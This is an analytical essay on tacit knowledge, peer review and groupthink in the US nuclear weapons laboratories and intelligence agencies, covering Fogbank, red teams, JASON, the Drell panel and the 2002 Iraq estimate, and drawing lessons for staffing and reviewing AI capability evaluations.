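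In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with the final batches. Its emergency effort, "Code Blue", missed the deadline, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix the production process, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant in Texas on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills.

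Staff reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records and built a modern factory, but the new material was too pure to work as intended. NNSA changed the process to restore the old level of impurity and recertified it in 2008. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* gives this account, drawing on a 2009 article in Los Alamos's own *Nuclear Weapons Journal*.

The Fogbank case seems slightly different from the loss of tacit knowledge it is often used to illustrate. If the original workers had known that the impurity mattered, they could have recorded it in a sentence. The records evidently didn't mention it, so the old plant had probably been getting the right result without anyone knowing why. Interviewing a retired worker might not have uncovered the reason either. A veteran on the factory floor could perhaps have noticed that the new batches looked or behaved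 differently, but the surest protection would have been to keep making and testing small amounts.

NNSA disputed the auditors' account in a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). The agency denied having lost the recipe but conceded that retirements had complicated the work. It called the difficulties normal for any new production line and said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. The Center also objected to a newspaper article that used the delay as evidence of declining expertise. That objection has some merit, since GAO mostly criticised management and noted that the factory's late start almost exactly matched the warhead's delay. With the full two years, NNSA might have found the impurity in time, but it would still have spent those years relearning something its predecessors had done routinely.

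Secrecy left NNSA few outside sources of help. When an ordinary factory closes, competitors, suppliers and customers usually keep some of its know-how, and engineers may have published the rest. Only people with clearances could have made or studied Fogbank, and once Y-12 stopped making it, hardly anyone was still doing that work. NNSA did use help from commercial companies, which suggests that some useful skill existed outside the programme.

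### Keeping skills in use

The laboratories have tried to save what departing staff know by interviewing retiring weapons scientists, often on video, and building up archives. Los Alamos still treats this work as unfinished. Its magazine's issue on the subject (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026) covers the lab's research archive (the National Security Research Center) and changes to how the lab teaches weapons work.

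Interviews and archives preserve reasons that official reports leave out, such as why a team rejected an option. They preserve judgement less well, as the designer who abandoned his textbook discovered. It is also hard to measure whether they produce better designers, because nuclear tests were what used to show who had been right.

Design exercises come closer to real practice. In the 2000s Los Alamos and Livermore competed to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which was meant to be easier to make and to need no nuclear test. The National Academies judged that the contest had motivated staff and produced innovative designs. But it had two serious faults. The rival teams had no chance to criticise each other's ideas before presenting them to officials, which left lasting resentment. And because Congress stopped the funding in 2008, nobody built the winning design or found out whether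 it was practical.

In 2015 the National Academies were "deeply concerned" that nuclear weapons designers no longer practised the full range of design skills, from conceiving a new weapon to producing an engineering prototype. The laboratories had not held a design competition covering that full range since 1992. Refurbishing warheads gave designers some practice, but it largely involved rebuilding old designs. The Academies expected the number of scientists with hands-on experience of weapons design or nuclear tests to fall to zero "in the next decade or so", which means about now.

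The National Academies' remedy was a competition roughly every five years in which a few dozen people would design and build a prototype and test it without a nuclear explosion. The prototype would never enter the stockpile. They expected critics to object that the competition would prepare the country to make new weapons quickly and could encourage an arms race. That is a real drawback, and most other fields where people need practice have no close equivalent.

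Work on a new warhead may since have supplied some of the missing practice. By 2020 the government was planning the W93, which TWZ described as the first new US warhead design due to enter service since the W88 in 1989. Officials said they would base it on designs the country had already tested. Reusing tested designs makes the warhead easier to certify, but it may also exercise less of the skill the National Academies were worried about.

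### What AI evaluators know but do not write down

AI evaluators have far better records than Y-12 did, because they can save the exact test code, every setting and every word the model produced. But published accounts of their work show experienced people making decisions that a newcomer couldn't make from the logs alone.

Elicitation is the clearest case. When a model fails a task, an evaluator has to decide whether the model has reached its limit or needs a different prompt, another tool or more time. AISI raised its token budget and found abilities that had not appeared in shorter runs. AISI has published the finding, so that knowledge is now explicit and any evaluator can copy the larger budget. The skill was in suspecting that the budget was limiting the model's performance, and the next hidden limit will probably be something else.

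Reading transcripts, which the International Network advises, also takes practice. A transcript can run to thousands of lines, and a reader has to notice when a model gave up oddly early or reached a correct answer through steps that make no sense. Another model can sort the transcripts first, but someone still has to tell it what counts as odd and check for what it missed.

Evaluators must also recognise when the test is broken. In Starace's comparison of scaffolds, the size of the gap depended on how one counted runs spoiled by a software defect. The scores alone could not show which failures the model had caused, so someone had to examine the runs and trace the fault to the software.

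A test can also depend on a detail nobody knew mattered, as Fogbank depended on an impurity. Suppose an old evaluation worked only because the company hosting the model used a certain default setting, or because a website in one of the tasks had a certain layout. If nobody knew this mattered, nobody would have logged it. Once the setting or layout changed, the same code would give a different score, and a new team could easily mistake this for a change in the model.

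Staff turnover makes such mistakes more likely, and secrecy makes turnover more damaging. An evaluator who leaves a classified project usually loses access to the files and may not discuss them with a new employer, whereas one who leaves an open project can still answer former colleagues' questions and use the same methods in the next job. Newcomers cannot read past cases to prepare until they have a clearance. CAISSI, which has lost two directors, no longer publishes its evaluations, so potential recruits from outside have no recent examples to learn from.

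In the invented case, suppose that the two people who raised Evaluator A's score from 12% to 40% resign. Their prompts and settings remain on file. A year later, their successors run the same prompts on a new model and get 15%. The model may be less capable, or the old prompts may suit it badly. The people who devised the method would probably have tried to adapt it before accepting the score. The successors report 15% without adapting it, and because the method is secret, no other evaluator can tell them whether it still works.

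The weapons laboratories had to accept this kind of uncertainty because they could not repeat a nuclear test. AI evaluators can check a handover before anyone leaves, as long as they keep access to the old models. New staff could try to reproduce a known result from the files alone, then look for a fault that experienced colleagues had deliberately put into a familiar test. If they got 12% where the files recorded 40%, they could still ask those colleagues why.

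## How does peer review work among people with clearances?

Even experienced weapons designers make mistakes, and until 1992 a nuclear test could reveal those mistakes. Since then, the three US weapons laboratories have relied much more on colleagues to check each other's work. These reviewers need clearances, so there are few of them, and many work for the same small group of employers.

In 2014 and 2015 a committee of the National Academies examined how well this works. The laboratories told it that they take part in about 800 reviews of weapons or weapons science each year. Roughly half were internal. The rest included experts from another laboratory or from outside the weapons programme, such as military officers, academics or staff of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE). These figures are rough because the laboratories counted differently. For example, only two of the three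 included their work on foreign weapons. The figures also cover everything from casual consultations with colleagues to formal reviews of high-stakes work.

### Why two laboratories can check each other

Los Alamos and Livermore both design the nuclear parts of warheads, so each employs people who can judge the other's work in depth. They also use different computer codes and physics models. In particular, they took fundamentally different approaches to plutonium's equation of state, which relates the metal's pressure, density and temperature. When two teams start from different assumptions and get similar results, both laboratories tend to trust the answer; otherwise, the teams look for the reason the results differ. According to the National Academies, the laboratories recently compared how well each approach fitted the data, which settled some long-standing disagreements and reduced the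 uncertainty in their simulations.

Agreement between two methods is strong evidence only if they don't share a fault. In the invented case, the four evaluators' methods shared one. Los Alamos and Livermore are less likely to share a fault, but they check their codes against the same archive of nuclear tests, and both labs could have left out the same physical process.

The two laboratories could also become less independent over time. Many staff and managers move from one to the other, and the Energy Department has encouraged the laboratories to share codes and methods. If both use the same code, a fault in it will affect both answers. The committee attributed this concern to "some observers" and did not cite a case of it happening. It advised the directors to watch who sits on review panels. It also recommended that the laboratories keep independent design teams with different methods,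 and judged that the benefits would probably outweigh the extra cost.

Sandia has no full counterpart in the United States. Because it can still test many of its non-nuclear parts directly, it depends less on reviewers to find out whether they work. Its reviews help reduce the number of expensive tests and get new hardware right the first time. Sandia also has an Independent Surety Assessment team ("surety" is the weapons programme's word for safety, security and reliability). Members serve for up to three years, work separately from the groups they assess and report to the laboratory's director, but they are all experts from within Sandia.

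The committee warned that reviewers can be too close to a technology to notice its subtle weaknesses, and Sandia supplied an example. Its staff had made a mathematical error in the design of a safety signal, part of the system that arms and fires a weapon. In-house reviews missed the error, but a reviewer from AWE who had not worked on weapons systems found it, and the US Air Force then made changes to reduce the problem. Outsiders only occasionally joined Sandia's component reviews, and the committee recommended using them more, as Sandia's new written procedure advised.

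Los Alamos and Livermore had strong rivals to challenge them but, except for the most important reviews, no written guidance on when to hold a review, whom to invite or what to do with the findings. A National Academies committee recommended short guidance that would match the rigour of a review to the work. It also saw the guidance as a way to pass on what older staff had learned when nuclear tests contradicted their predictions.

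### Three ways to challenge a warhead assessment

In 1996 and 1997 the laboratories carried out their first intensive review of a weapon since testing ended. They reviewed the W76, the Navy warhead that contains Fogbank. One team came from Los Alamos, which had designed the warhead, and Sandia's New Mexico site. The other came from Livermore and Sandia's California site. Each team studied the design, the nuclear test history and the inspection records, and judged for itself whether the warhead still met its military requirements and which parts needed replacing. The teams were not fully separate, because both drew most of their specialists on non-nuclear components from New Mexico. Their findings informed the plan to extend the warhead's life, although the Navy considerably influenced the plan's final contents.

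The laboratories learned how to organise later reviews from this exercise, called dual revalidation, but replaced it with smaller, less formal reviews that people considered less cumbersome. Dual revalidation was a large commitment, with two full teams working for years on one warhead. But a team that examines a whole warhead can find a problem nobody thought to ask about, and a smaller review of selected questions is less likely to do so.

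The U.S. Code's *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress* still allows, but does not require, the head of NNSA to set up "dual validation teams". Each team consists of experts from the laboratory that is not responsible for the warhead it reviews. The team has access to all inspection and underground test data for the stockpile, and must do its own calculations and pursue its own experiments.

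Since its defence act for fiscal year 2003, Congress has required the director of each laboratory to set up at least one red team, a group assigned to challenge a conclusion. Each team must include experts from both of the other laboratories. It reviews its own laboratory's annual warhead assessments and the results of any dual validation for weaknesses, then gives the director its findings and recommendations.

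The director must summarise and discuss the team's findings in the annual report to the Secretary of Energy. Under the law, as published by Counsel Stack, the Secretaries of Energy and Defense may add comments but must send the report to the president "without change". The president forwards it to Congress. If the president misses the March deadline, the laboratory directors must brief the congressional defence committees themselves. An earlier version of another provision, quoted in the U.S. Code, barred the president's representatives from acting against directors who gave the president or Congress their individual views on the stockpile.

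These rules make it hard for a director or a Secretary to hide a red team's objection from Congress. But the director sets up the red team and also writes the report's summary of its criticism. The submissions to the president and Congress must be entirely classified, so the public cannot learn how often red teams and directors disagree. The process is also slow. The GAO reported in 2007 that it took about 14 months. Officials told the auditors that they would immediately report any problem that required a nuclear test instead of waiting for the annual report.

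In 2008 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, together with NNSA, introduced the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process, which Congress later authorised and funded. To have one of the laboratory's warheads checked, the director of Los Alamos specifies the issues. A team at Livermore then assesses the warhead with its own models and simulations and sends its report straight to the director. The Los Alamos designers write a response, and the director draws on both documents in the annual letter on the stockpile. If the two sides still disagree, the director decides how much weight to give each.

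Both teams learn from comparing their methods, and Livermore gains a working model of a Los Alamos warhead that it can use if a problem appears later. Laboratory directors told the National Academies that the process succeeds largely because it has no winner or loser. No funding depends on the result, so the teams can admit doubts more freely.

The lasting resentment over the Reliable Replacement Warhead contest shows how badly criticism can go when the stakes are higher. Each team reviewed its rival's design in a large meeting attended by officials from NNSA and the Defense Department. The resentment gives some support to the directors' preference for private criticism, although the reviews also led to substantive improvements in both designs. But when the director chooses the questions for a private review, the second laboratory may never learn of a problem that nobody at the first suspects,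 unless its team happens to notice it while building its own model.

### Outsiders with clearances

JASON, which reviewed the laboratories' work on plutonium ageing, is less closely tied to the weapons programme. NNSA has described it as a panel of academics with experience in nuclear physics and the weapons programme. According to the Los Alamos Study Group's *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*, JASON dates from 1960 and does most of its work in an annual summer study. Its clients have included the Defense and Energy Departments, the intelligence agencies and the FBI. About half of its reports are unclassified.

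JASON reviewed the plutonium research in stages. Los Alamos and Livermore briefed its members in July 2004 and January 2005. In January 2006 the members examined how the laboratories had used old nuclear tests to estimate how long pits last, and in April they returned to the statistics. JASON wrote classified reports on its findings from these stages before completing the final review. The laboratories therefore faced questions from the same group several times, with months in between to do more work.

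The agency under review helps set the terms of the review. In 2018 a Senate committee told NNSA to have JASON assess its research on plutonium ageing. The request was too broad for one summer, so NNSA, JASON and the committee's staff agreed to start with a short letter on progress since 2006. NNSA sent the letter to Congress with separate responses from the two laboratories, so members could compare the criticism with the replies. JASON's formal findings and recommendation were in a classified appendix.

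JASON has nonetheless given answers that its sponsors would not have welcomed. Lobsenz reported that JASON told the Energy Department to do more experiments and arrange more independent review of them before claiming the Reliable Replacement Warhead would work without nuclear testing. Opponents of nuclear weapons welcomed this as a setback for the project.

In 2009 a House subcommittee asked JASON to review the programmes that extend warheads' lives. Arms Control Today's *Scientists See Stockpile Lasting for Decades* reported that JASON had access to classified design information and that the subcommittee released a summary. JASON found no evidence that accumulated changes had made today's warheads riskier to certify, and concluded that existing methods could keep them in service for decades. The Federation of American Scientists thought JASON had apparently prevented a wasteful replacement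 programme, but Representative Michael Turner said the report did not give him confidence that the laboratories could maintain the stockpile in the long term under a test ban. Readers with only the summary could not check which interpretation fitted the classified evidence better.

Outside reviews can also be superficial. Paul Robinson, a former director of Sandia, told Congress that early in his career at Los Alamos, large committees of academics, mostly unfamiliar with the laboratory's work, had carried out reviews of a "cursory nature". His written answers are printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Governance, Oversight, and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2012). Robinson was arguing for giving the laboratories more freedom, so he had a reason to stress their overseers' failings. But his complaint is plausible, since a visitor who doesn't understand the work can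 easily miss its faults.

A reviewer's lack of weapons experience matters less if they have other relevant expertise. Los Alamos and Livermore once disagreed about how much plutonium ageing mattered. An expert on nuclear fuel who had never worked on weapons suggested another way to study it, and both laboratories adopted the idea.

### Warnings that insiders had not acted on

In the spring of 1990 the weapons laboratories recommended that the Air Force stop loading SRAM-A nuclear missiles onto bombers waiting on runways. They also called for urgent safety changes to nuclear artillery shells in Europe. According to von Hippel's *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB*, the House Armed Services Committee responded by appointing a panel of three senior physicists. Sidney Drell of Stanford chaired it, joined by Charles Townes of Berkeley and John Foster, a former director of Livermore. The panel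 reported in December.

The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) contains the unclassified part of a report. Some serious problems had gone unaddressed for at least a decade after insiders identified them. People had warned since 1974 that a fire or crash at an air base could cause a SRAM-A missile to scatter plutonium or even produce a nuclear explosion. The Defense Secretary took the missiles off alert only in June 1990, after the danger became public. Sandia had developed a better electrical safety system in 1972, but by 1990 only about half the stockpile had it.

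Insiders had therefore found these dangers, but had not persuaded the government to fix them soon enough. The Drell panel explained that Cold War programmes had prioritised military performance, such as getting the most explosive power for a given weight. It also saw conflicts of interest in the two groups that dealt with weapon safety. The military service that used a weapon always chaired them, and most members usually reported to that service. An officer who pressed a safety concern could delay a weapon that their own superiors wanted.

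Another problem had come to light only recently, when faster computers allowed the laboratories to simulate accidents in three dimensions instead of two. The simulations showed that some warheads carried a greater risk of an accidental nuclear explosion than anyone had believed. Since 1968, the standard had been that the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million if the conventional explosive went off at a single point. Von Hippel inferred from the public text that some warheads did not meet this standard. Before three-dimensional simulations, a second laboratory using its own two-dimensional code could easily have repeated the first one's mistake, because both would have simplified the accident in the same way.

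The panel proposed a red team for every nuclear weapon. Los Alamos and Livermore would chair the reviews of each other's designs, and a military agency would organise the challenge to how the armed forces handled the weapons. Nobody who had helped develop a weapon could join its red team. If reviewers and designers could not settle a safety dispute, the team could take it as high as the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. A small advisory committee, similar to Britain's Nuclear Weapons Safety Committee, would oversee the reviews and report to both Secretaries. The panel also wanted officials to demand proof that a weapon was safe, rather than accept a lack of evidence that it was unsafe.

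The red teams that Congress required twelve years later are less independent in one respect. They report to the director whose assessment they challenge, and their findings reach the Secretaries through the director's summary.

Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, studied the same safety concerns for members of Congress who wanted to ban nuclear tests. He disagreed with the panel about whether completely new, safer designs would be worth the many tests they required. But von Hippel found little disagreement between them about the problems in existing weapons, which makes the panel's account more credible. Later in the decade, the Los Alamos Study Group, which was critical of the weapons programme, judged in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that the government had mostly resolved the panel's concerns, partly by retiring weapons.

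### What made the reviews informative

The best evidence supports using reviewers with different methods or backgrounds. The AWE reviewer found a specific error that Sandia's staff had missed, and Los Alamos and Livermore narrowed their uncertainty about plutonium by comparing separate approaches. Livermore also checked the Los Alamos finding about Castle Bravo. However, the laboratories chose most of the examples they gave the National Academies, and the committee knew of few reviews that had led to a major change of course. Hundreds of reviews take place each year, so a handful of successes cannot show how often outside reviewers find something important.

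Reviewers also need the full record. The U.S. Code requires NNSA to plan for each laboratory to have "full and complete access to all weapons data" so that peer review can be rigorous. The case for full access is partly common sense, but the Army officers' mistake at Oak Ridge also supports it.

The committee suggested that the most important benefit of a review may come before it starts, when designers have to repeat their calculations and explain their choices, and may notice a subtle mistake that a reviewer would miss. This is a reasonable opinion from people who know the work, but the committee didn't count the errors designers had found this way. The directors' view that reviews work best without winners and losers is also mainly opinion. Its main supporting case is the resentment over the replacement warhead.

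The committee looked for reviews that had failed to find a problem and found no clear example. This is only mildly reassuring, because an error in the nuclear parts of a warhead that every reviewer missed could stay hidden for decades without a nuclear test. GAO auditors, who are outside the weapons programme, did find a failure in the refurbishment of the B61 bomb, where the Air Force had not adequately reviewed NNSA's design and testing. A proper review would have alerted the Defense Department that NNSA was missing some of its goals.

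Even a sound review achieves little if nobody acts on it. The National Academies committee heard that the Air Force or Navy had sometimes not adopted the reviewers' recommendations, perhaps because of cost. The Drell panel hoped that a direct route to the Secretaries would prevent long delays. The neglected warnings about the SRAM-A show why it wanted one, though not that such a route would have been enough. The warnings had circulated for 16 years before the Defense Secretary took the missile off alert, and by then the public knew about the danger.

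## Do closed groups of experts agree too easily?

Reviewers who have spent years in the same small community of people with clearances may share its assumptions. Research gives only weak support to the best-known theory about this, the psychologist Irving Janis's idea of groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group suppress their doubts and agree too early. There is much stronger evidence that groups mostly discuss what all their members already know and overlook facts that only one member knows. Compartmentalized work produces many such facts, because each person is deliberately told only part of the information.

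### Groupthink

Janis developed his theory of groupthink in the early 1970s from US foreign policy failures, such as the escalation of the Vietnam War. He expected groupthink in cohesive groups that were under stress and badly organised, for example because they had no contact with outside experts or because their leader announced a preference before anyone else had spoken. According to The Psychologist, Janis reasoned that decisions about matters such as war cause stress, and that people under stress stop searching for information, distort warnings and rationalise. A small team with security clearances and only a few days to decide whether a powerful AI model is safe could easily fit this description.

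Much of the evidence for groupthink comes from case studies of notorious failures. These cannot show how often equally cohesive groups decide well, and a researcher who knows that a decision went wrong can usually find signs of groupthink in it. Better tests are scarce. *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* counted fewer than two dozen empirical investigations, and Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) called the evidence "at best, mixed". In 2011, Rose's *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* found that researchers had still adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, was more favourable, but valued the theory largely for the research it had prompted. Janis's list of symptoms is still a reasonable checklist for teams examining their own habits, but it is a poor predictor of which teams will fail.

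### What only one person knows

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four of each. When every member read all the information about the candidates, 83% of 18 groups chose A.

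Stasser and Titus divided up the information for another 38 groups. Each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and no two members read the same pair. Together the four students still had A's complete description, and the experimenters had warned them that others might know things they didn't. Only seven of these groups (18%) chose A, and all seven had started with at least two members who favoured A.

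Discussion tended to make the mistake more common. In one version of the experiment, the partial descriptions made B look best, and 61% of the students preferred B before discussion and 75% did afterwards. Stasser and Titus had expected groups to share more information when their members started out divided between B and C, but those groups did no better.

Psychologists call it a hidden profile when a group can find the best answer only by pooling facts that different members hold. Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. They did better when they brought up more of the facts that only one member knew. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) studied groups choosing which of two professors had been nominated for a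 teaching award. The groups talked more about what they all knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

Most of these experiments were short and had low stakes, so they may exaggerate the problem for professionals. The students in 1985 also had to hand back the descriptions before they talked, whereas experts can usually consult their documents. Groups may also do better when their members know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had three-person groups work out who had committed a crime. When each member had clues that nobody else had, groups of people who knew each other were more likely to name the right suspect than groups of strangers. This favours a small permanent evaluation team over a panel of officials from several agencies who have just met.

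Compartmentalization should make hidden profiles more common and harder to solve. Suppose four people with clearances assess an AI model. They all know four reassuring facts about its results, and each knows two worrying facts that the others do not. Each sees four reasons to approve the model and two to hold it back, but together they know eight reasons to hold it back. The students could have solved such a puzzle by talking, but the evaluators may not be allowed to share what they know, and may not realise that their colleagues have anything to share.

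Allowing people to talk would not fully solve the problem, because they tend to discount new facts that count against the option they already prefer. Experiments suggest that this tendency alone would lead almost half of groups to choose wrongly, even after they had exchanged all the relevant information.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies stated in a classified National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for policymakers, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded five months later and found neither stockpiles nor an active nuclear programme. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) concluded that most of the estimate's main judgments were unsupported by the intelligence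 behind them or overstated it.

The analysts had never tested their initial assumption that Iraq still had active weapons programmes. The suspicion was reasonable, because Iraq had hidden such programmes before 1991 and lied to United Nations inspectors about them. But after the inspectors left in 1998, the agencies had no human source inside Iraq reporting on these weapons, and they came to treat the suspicion as a fact. Managers told intelligence collectors to find out where the weapons were, not whether there were any. Analysts generally assumed that sources who denied the programmes were lying or ill informed. They attributed the lack of clear evidence to Iraqi deception, so finding nothing could not count against the assumption. When inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no weapons work at a suspect vaccine institute, analysts blamed the inspectors' inexperience.

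Some judgments rested on a chain of earlier judgments. Analysts took a particular type of tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. From this they inferred that Iraq might be moving chemical weapons around, and then that it had resumed production and might have as much as 500 tonnes. If, for illustration, each of these three steps had a 70% chance of being right, the whole chain would have about a 34% chance. The estimate did not disclose that the conclusion depended on such a chain.

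Outside experts might have noticed this, but managers skipped the usual outside review because they had less than three weeks to produce an estimate that would typically take three to six months. The vice chairman of the council that produced it told the committee that outsiders would have been "an amen chorus", since "there was nobody out there with different views". The agencies also did not use their red teams and devil's advocates to challenge assumptions, because nobody saw a need. The CIA did ask contractors to analyse some aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy, but it supplied all their information, and they finished in a day. The committee regarded this as an example of groupthink.

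The claim that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile laboratories came mainly from one man, an Iraqi defector in Germany code-named Curveball. American intelligence had no direct access to him, and the US officers responsible for his case mostly translated and passed on reports from the foreign officials who questioned him. The CIA also kept important information about its Iraqi sources, including information about the mobile laboratory reports, from most of the analysts who needed it. The one American intelligence officer known to have met Curveball doubted his reliability, and said so shortly before Secretary of State Colin Powell used the claim at the United Nations in February 2003. As in a hidden profile, the people who wrote the assessment did not have the facts that would have weakened it. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had invented the story.

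Some agencies disagreed, and the estimate recorded their objections. The Air Force said Iraq's small drones were more likely to have other missions than to deliver biological weapons, and the committee found this view closer to the evidence than the main text. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not accept that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Energy Department specialists, who knew more about enrichment than most of the people who outvoted them, doubted that the tubes were for enriching uranium. The public version of the estimate did not name the dissenting agencies and left out the Air Force's objection, so readers without clearances could not tell that the doubters included relevant experts.

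The committee called all this groupthink, but the case fits Janis's theory only loosely, because the people involved worked in many agencies, some of them rivals, and were not one close-knit group. They shared an assumption, lacked good evidence and did not pass on what they had. Political pressure is another possible explanation. The committee found no evidence of it, but Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) said the shift between earlier assessments and the October estimate suggested, without proving, that policymakers had influenced the agencies. A long-held assumption does not by itself explain a sudden change in 2002. The attacks of September 2001 might, because critics had blamed the agencies for missing them and analysts may have become more afraid of missing another threat.

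### Two dissenters in the weapons laboratories

In March 1987 five members of the House of Representatives and Senator Edward Kennedy wrote to the director of Livermore. The Reagan administration was arguing that the country could not keep its warheads reliable without nuclear tests, and the legislators wanted an independent review of the classified evidence. They asked for Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist who had already criticised some of that evidence.

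The director agreed, though he called the request unusual. He pointed out that Kidder had no recent experience designing weapons and was not responsible for judging their reliability. He also asked George Miller, who ran the laboratory's weapons programme, to write a separate analysis. Congress therefore received two reports from the same laboratory, both with unclassified versions.

Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability*, argued that the United States needed to keep testing nuclear weapons. A third of the designs deployed since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems, and in three-quarters of those cases a test had also revealed the problem. Two recently manufactured warheads had produced less energy than experienced designers predicted, and nobody could explain why. They warned that scientific judgment might decline within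 three to five years without tests. They also described an attempt to build exact copies of a 1960s rocket motor. Insulation from a new supplier met the original specification but wore away faster, which engineers discovered only when they fired a complete motor.

Kidder concluded in *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* that the existing warheads were robust enough to rebuild without test explosions. He found that the 14 problem designs that supporters of testing usually cited had little relevance to the stockpile of 1987. In *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, an exchange with another defender of testing, he argued that three of the cited warheads had not been tested adequately before deployment and that no nuclear test had been needed to find or fix the faults in three others. Miller and colleagues replied to this kind of argument that no weapon is ever "thoroughly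 tested", because nobody can afford to test a design under every condition.

Later experience favours Kidder, though not conclusively. The National Research Council gave a favourable verdict on stockpile stewardship in 2012, but by then the laboratories had received far more money and computing power than they had in 1987. This was roughly what Kidder had recommended when he called for a funded programme to prepare for a test ban. His report did not end the debate, and ten years after it appeared, a U.S. Senate hearing on the test ban treaty reprinted Livermore's case for testing.

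Bob Peurifoy had a harder time being heard, even though he had joined Sandia as an engineer in 1952 and become its director of weapon development in 1973. According to PBS's *The Accident Report*, he and Bill Stevens, the first head of Sandia's nuclear safety department, were shocked to find how vulnerable the weapons were to accidents. A fire could damage the electronics in older warheads in unpredictable ways. Sandia already had a safer electrical system, and Peurifoy wanted to install it in the old weapons or retire them.

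Colleagues objected that this would make Sandia look as if it had made mistakes, and that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway. In 1974 Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, put the warning in a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission, which angered officials in Washington. For the next 15 years Peurifoy's allies showed charred circuit boards to military and government audiences. Stevens estimated that they briefed more than 5,000 people outside Sandia. Peurifoy also refused to approve new weapons without the safer system, and new designs included it from 1976. He had no such power over weapons the armed forces already held.

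In 1988 an official review of safety management used the SRAM-A missile as its main example of failure, but this had little immediate effect. The following spring Peurifoy got 30 minutes with Senator John Glenn, who was visiting Sandia, and Glenn raised the matter with the Energy Secretary. Peurifoy was also an important source for Washington Post articles that added to the pressure in 1990. The Defense Secretary took the missiles off alert that June.

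Both men needed someone outside the laboratory who had authority over it. Kidder had that support from the start, because members of Congress chose him and asked the laboratory to give him the documents. Peurifoy had better technical credentials for his subject and physical evidence that anyone could look at, but he spent most of his campaign trying to persuade people whose decisions he was criticising. He later told the journalist Eric Schlosser that he regretted not being braver.

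Much of Peurifoy's story comes from him and his friends, and people tend to remember the dissenters who turned out to be right. Nobody has counted how many persistent critics inside the laboratories were wrong. An organisation therefore needs a way to check a dissenter's claim quickly, whether or not the dissenter is persuasive.

### Devil's advocates, rival teams and checklists

The easiest remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the group's preferred choice regardless of their own view. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports an experiment in which groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but also had more personal conflict. The benefit may be smaller when the hidden facts are harder to uncover. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues tested a related advocacy procedure,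 which led groups to discuss more of both the information everyone knew and the information only one member knew.

Someone who sincerely disagrees seems to be more useful than an assigned devil's advocate. In 2001, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared sincere dissenters with three versions of the devil's advocate and found that the sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking than any of the three versions. Colleagues may take an objection less seriously when they know that the speaker has to make it. But the experiment measured what people thought of, not whether they reached the right answer. Managers also can't order someone to disagree sincerely, though they can choose people with different views and avoid punishing them for voicing those views.

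Rival teams bring real disagreement, but they can have their own blind spots. In 1976 the CIA gave outside critics, later known as Team B, access to its secret files on Soviet forces. The organisers chose people who already thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union, so the critics shared an assumption too. Team B found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a new kind of submarine detection system, but suggested that it might have deployed one anyway. In 2002 CIA analysts made much the same mistake about Iraq. A rival team is most useful when both sides agree in advance on what evidence would settle the dispute, as the three weapons laboratories could when they still had nuclear tests.

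After the Iraq failure, US intelligence agencies put more emphasis on structured analytic techniques, which are written procedures meant to counter bias. In one of them, the analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts list every plausible explanation and mark which pieces of evidence are inconsistent with each. Using it in 2002 should have helped, because analysts would have had to list "Iraq has no active programme" as a possibility, although the technique cannot supply facts that none of the analysts know. Dhami, Belton and Mandel tested the technique in 2019 by randomly assigning 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not. The trained analysts did not follow all the steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

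### Scored forecasts

If staff put numbers on their forecasts, the team can find out who has been right. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that before Evaluator A improved its elicitation, one staff member had given the model a 5% chance of scoring above 20%, and another had given it a 50% chance. The model then reached 40%, so the first forecast would get a Brier score of about 0.90 and the second 0.25. A single result may be luck, but after a few dozen the team would know whose doubts to take seriously.

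From 2010 to 2020, US intelligence staff with clearances could bet play money on world events in a classified prediction market, where the price of a bet served as the group's estimate of the event's probability. Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared these prices with the agencies' written analysis of the same questions and found the market more accurate. Most of the written reports did not give probabilities, so readers had to estimate what probability the wording implied. Mandel (2019) objected that the conclusion was premature because some of the error might have come from the readers. People trading in the market could probably also read the reports.

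Goldstein and colleagues (2015) compared the classified prediction market with the Good Judgment Project, a large group of volunteers who used public information. The project's best method of combining forecasts had an error roughly a third lower than the market's. Much of the difference seems to come from how the forecasts were combined, since the volunteers did about as well as the cleared analysts when they used a prediction market of their own. The result is nevertheless often cited as proof that amateurs beat analysts with access to secrets.

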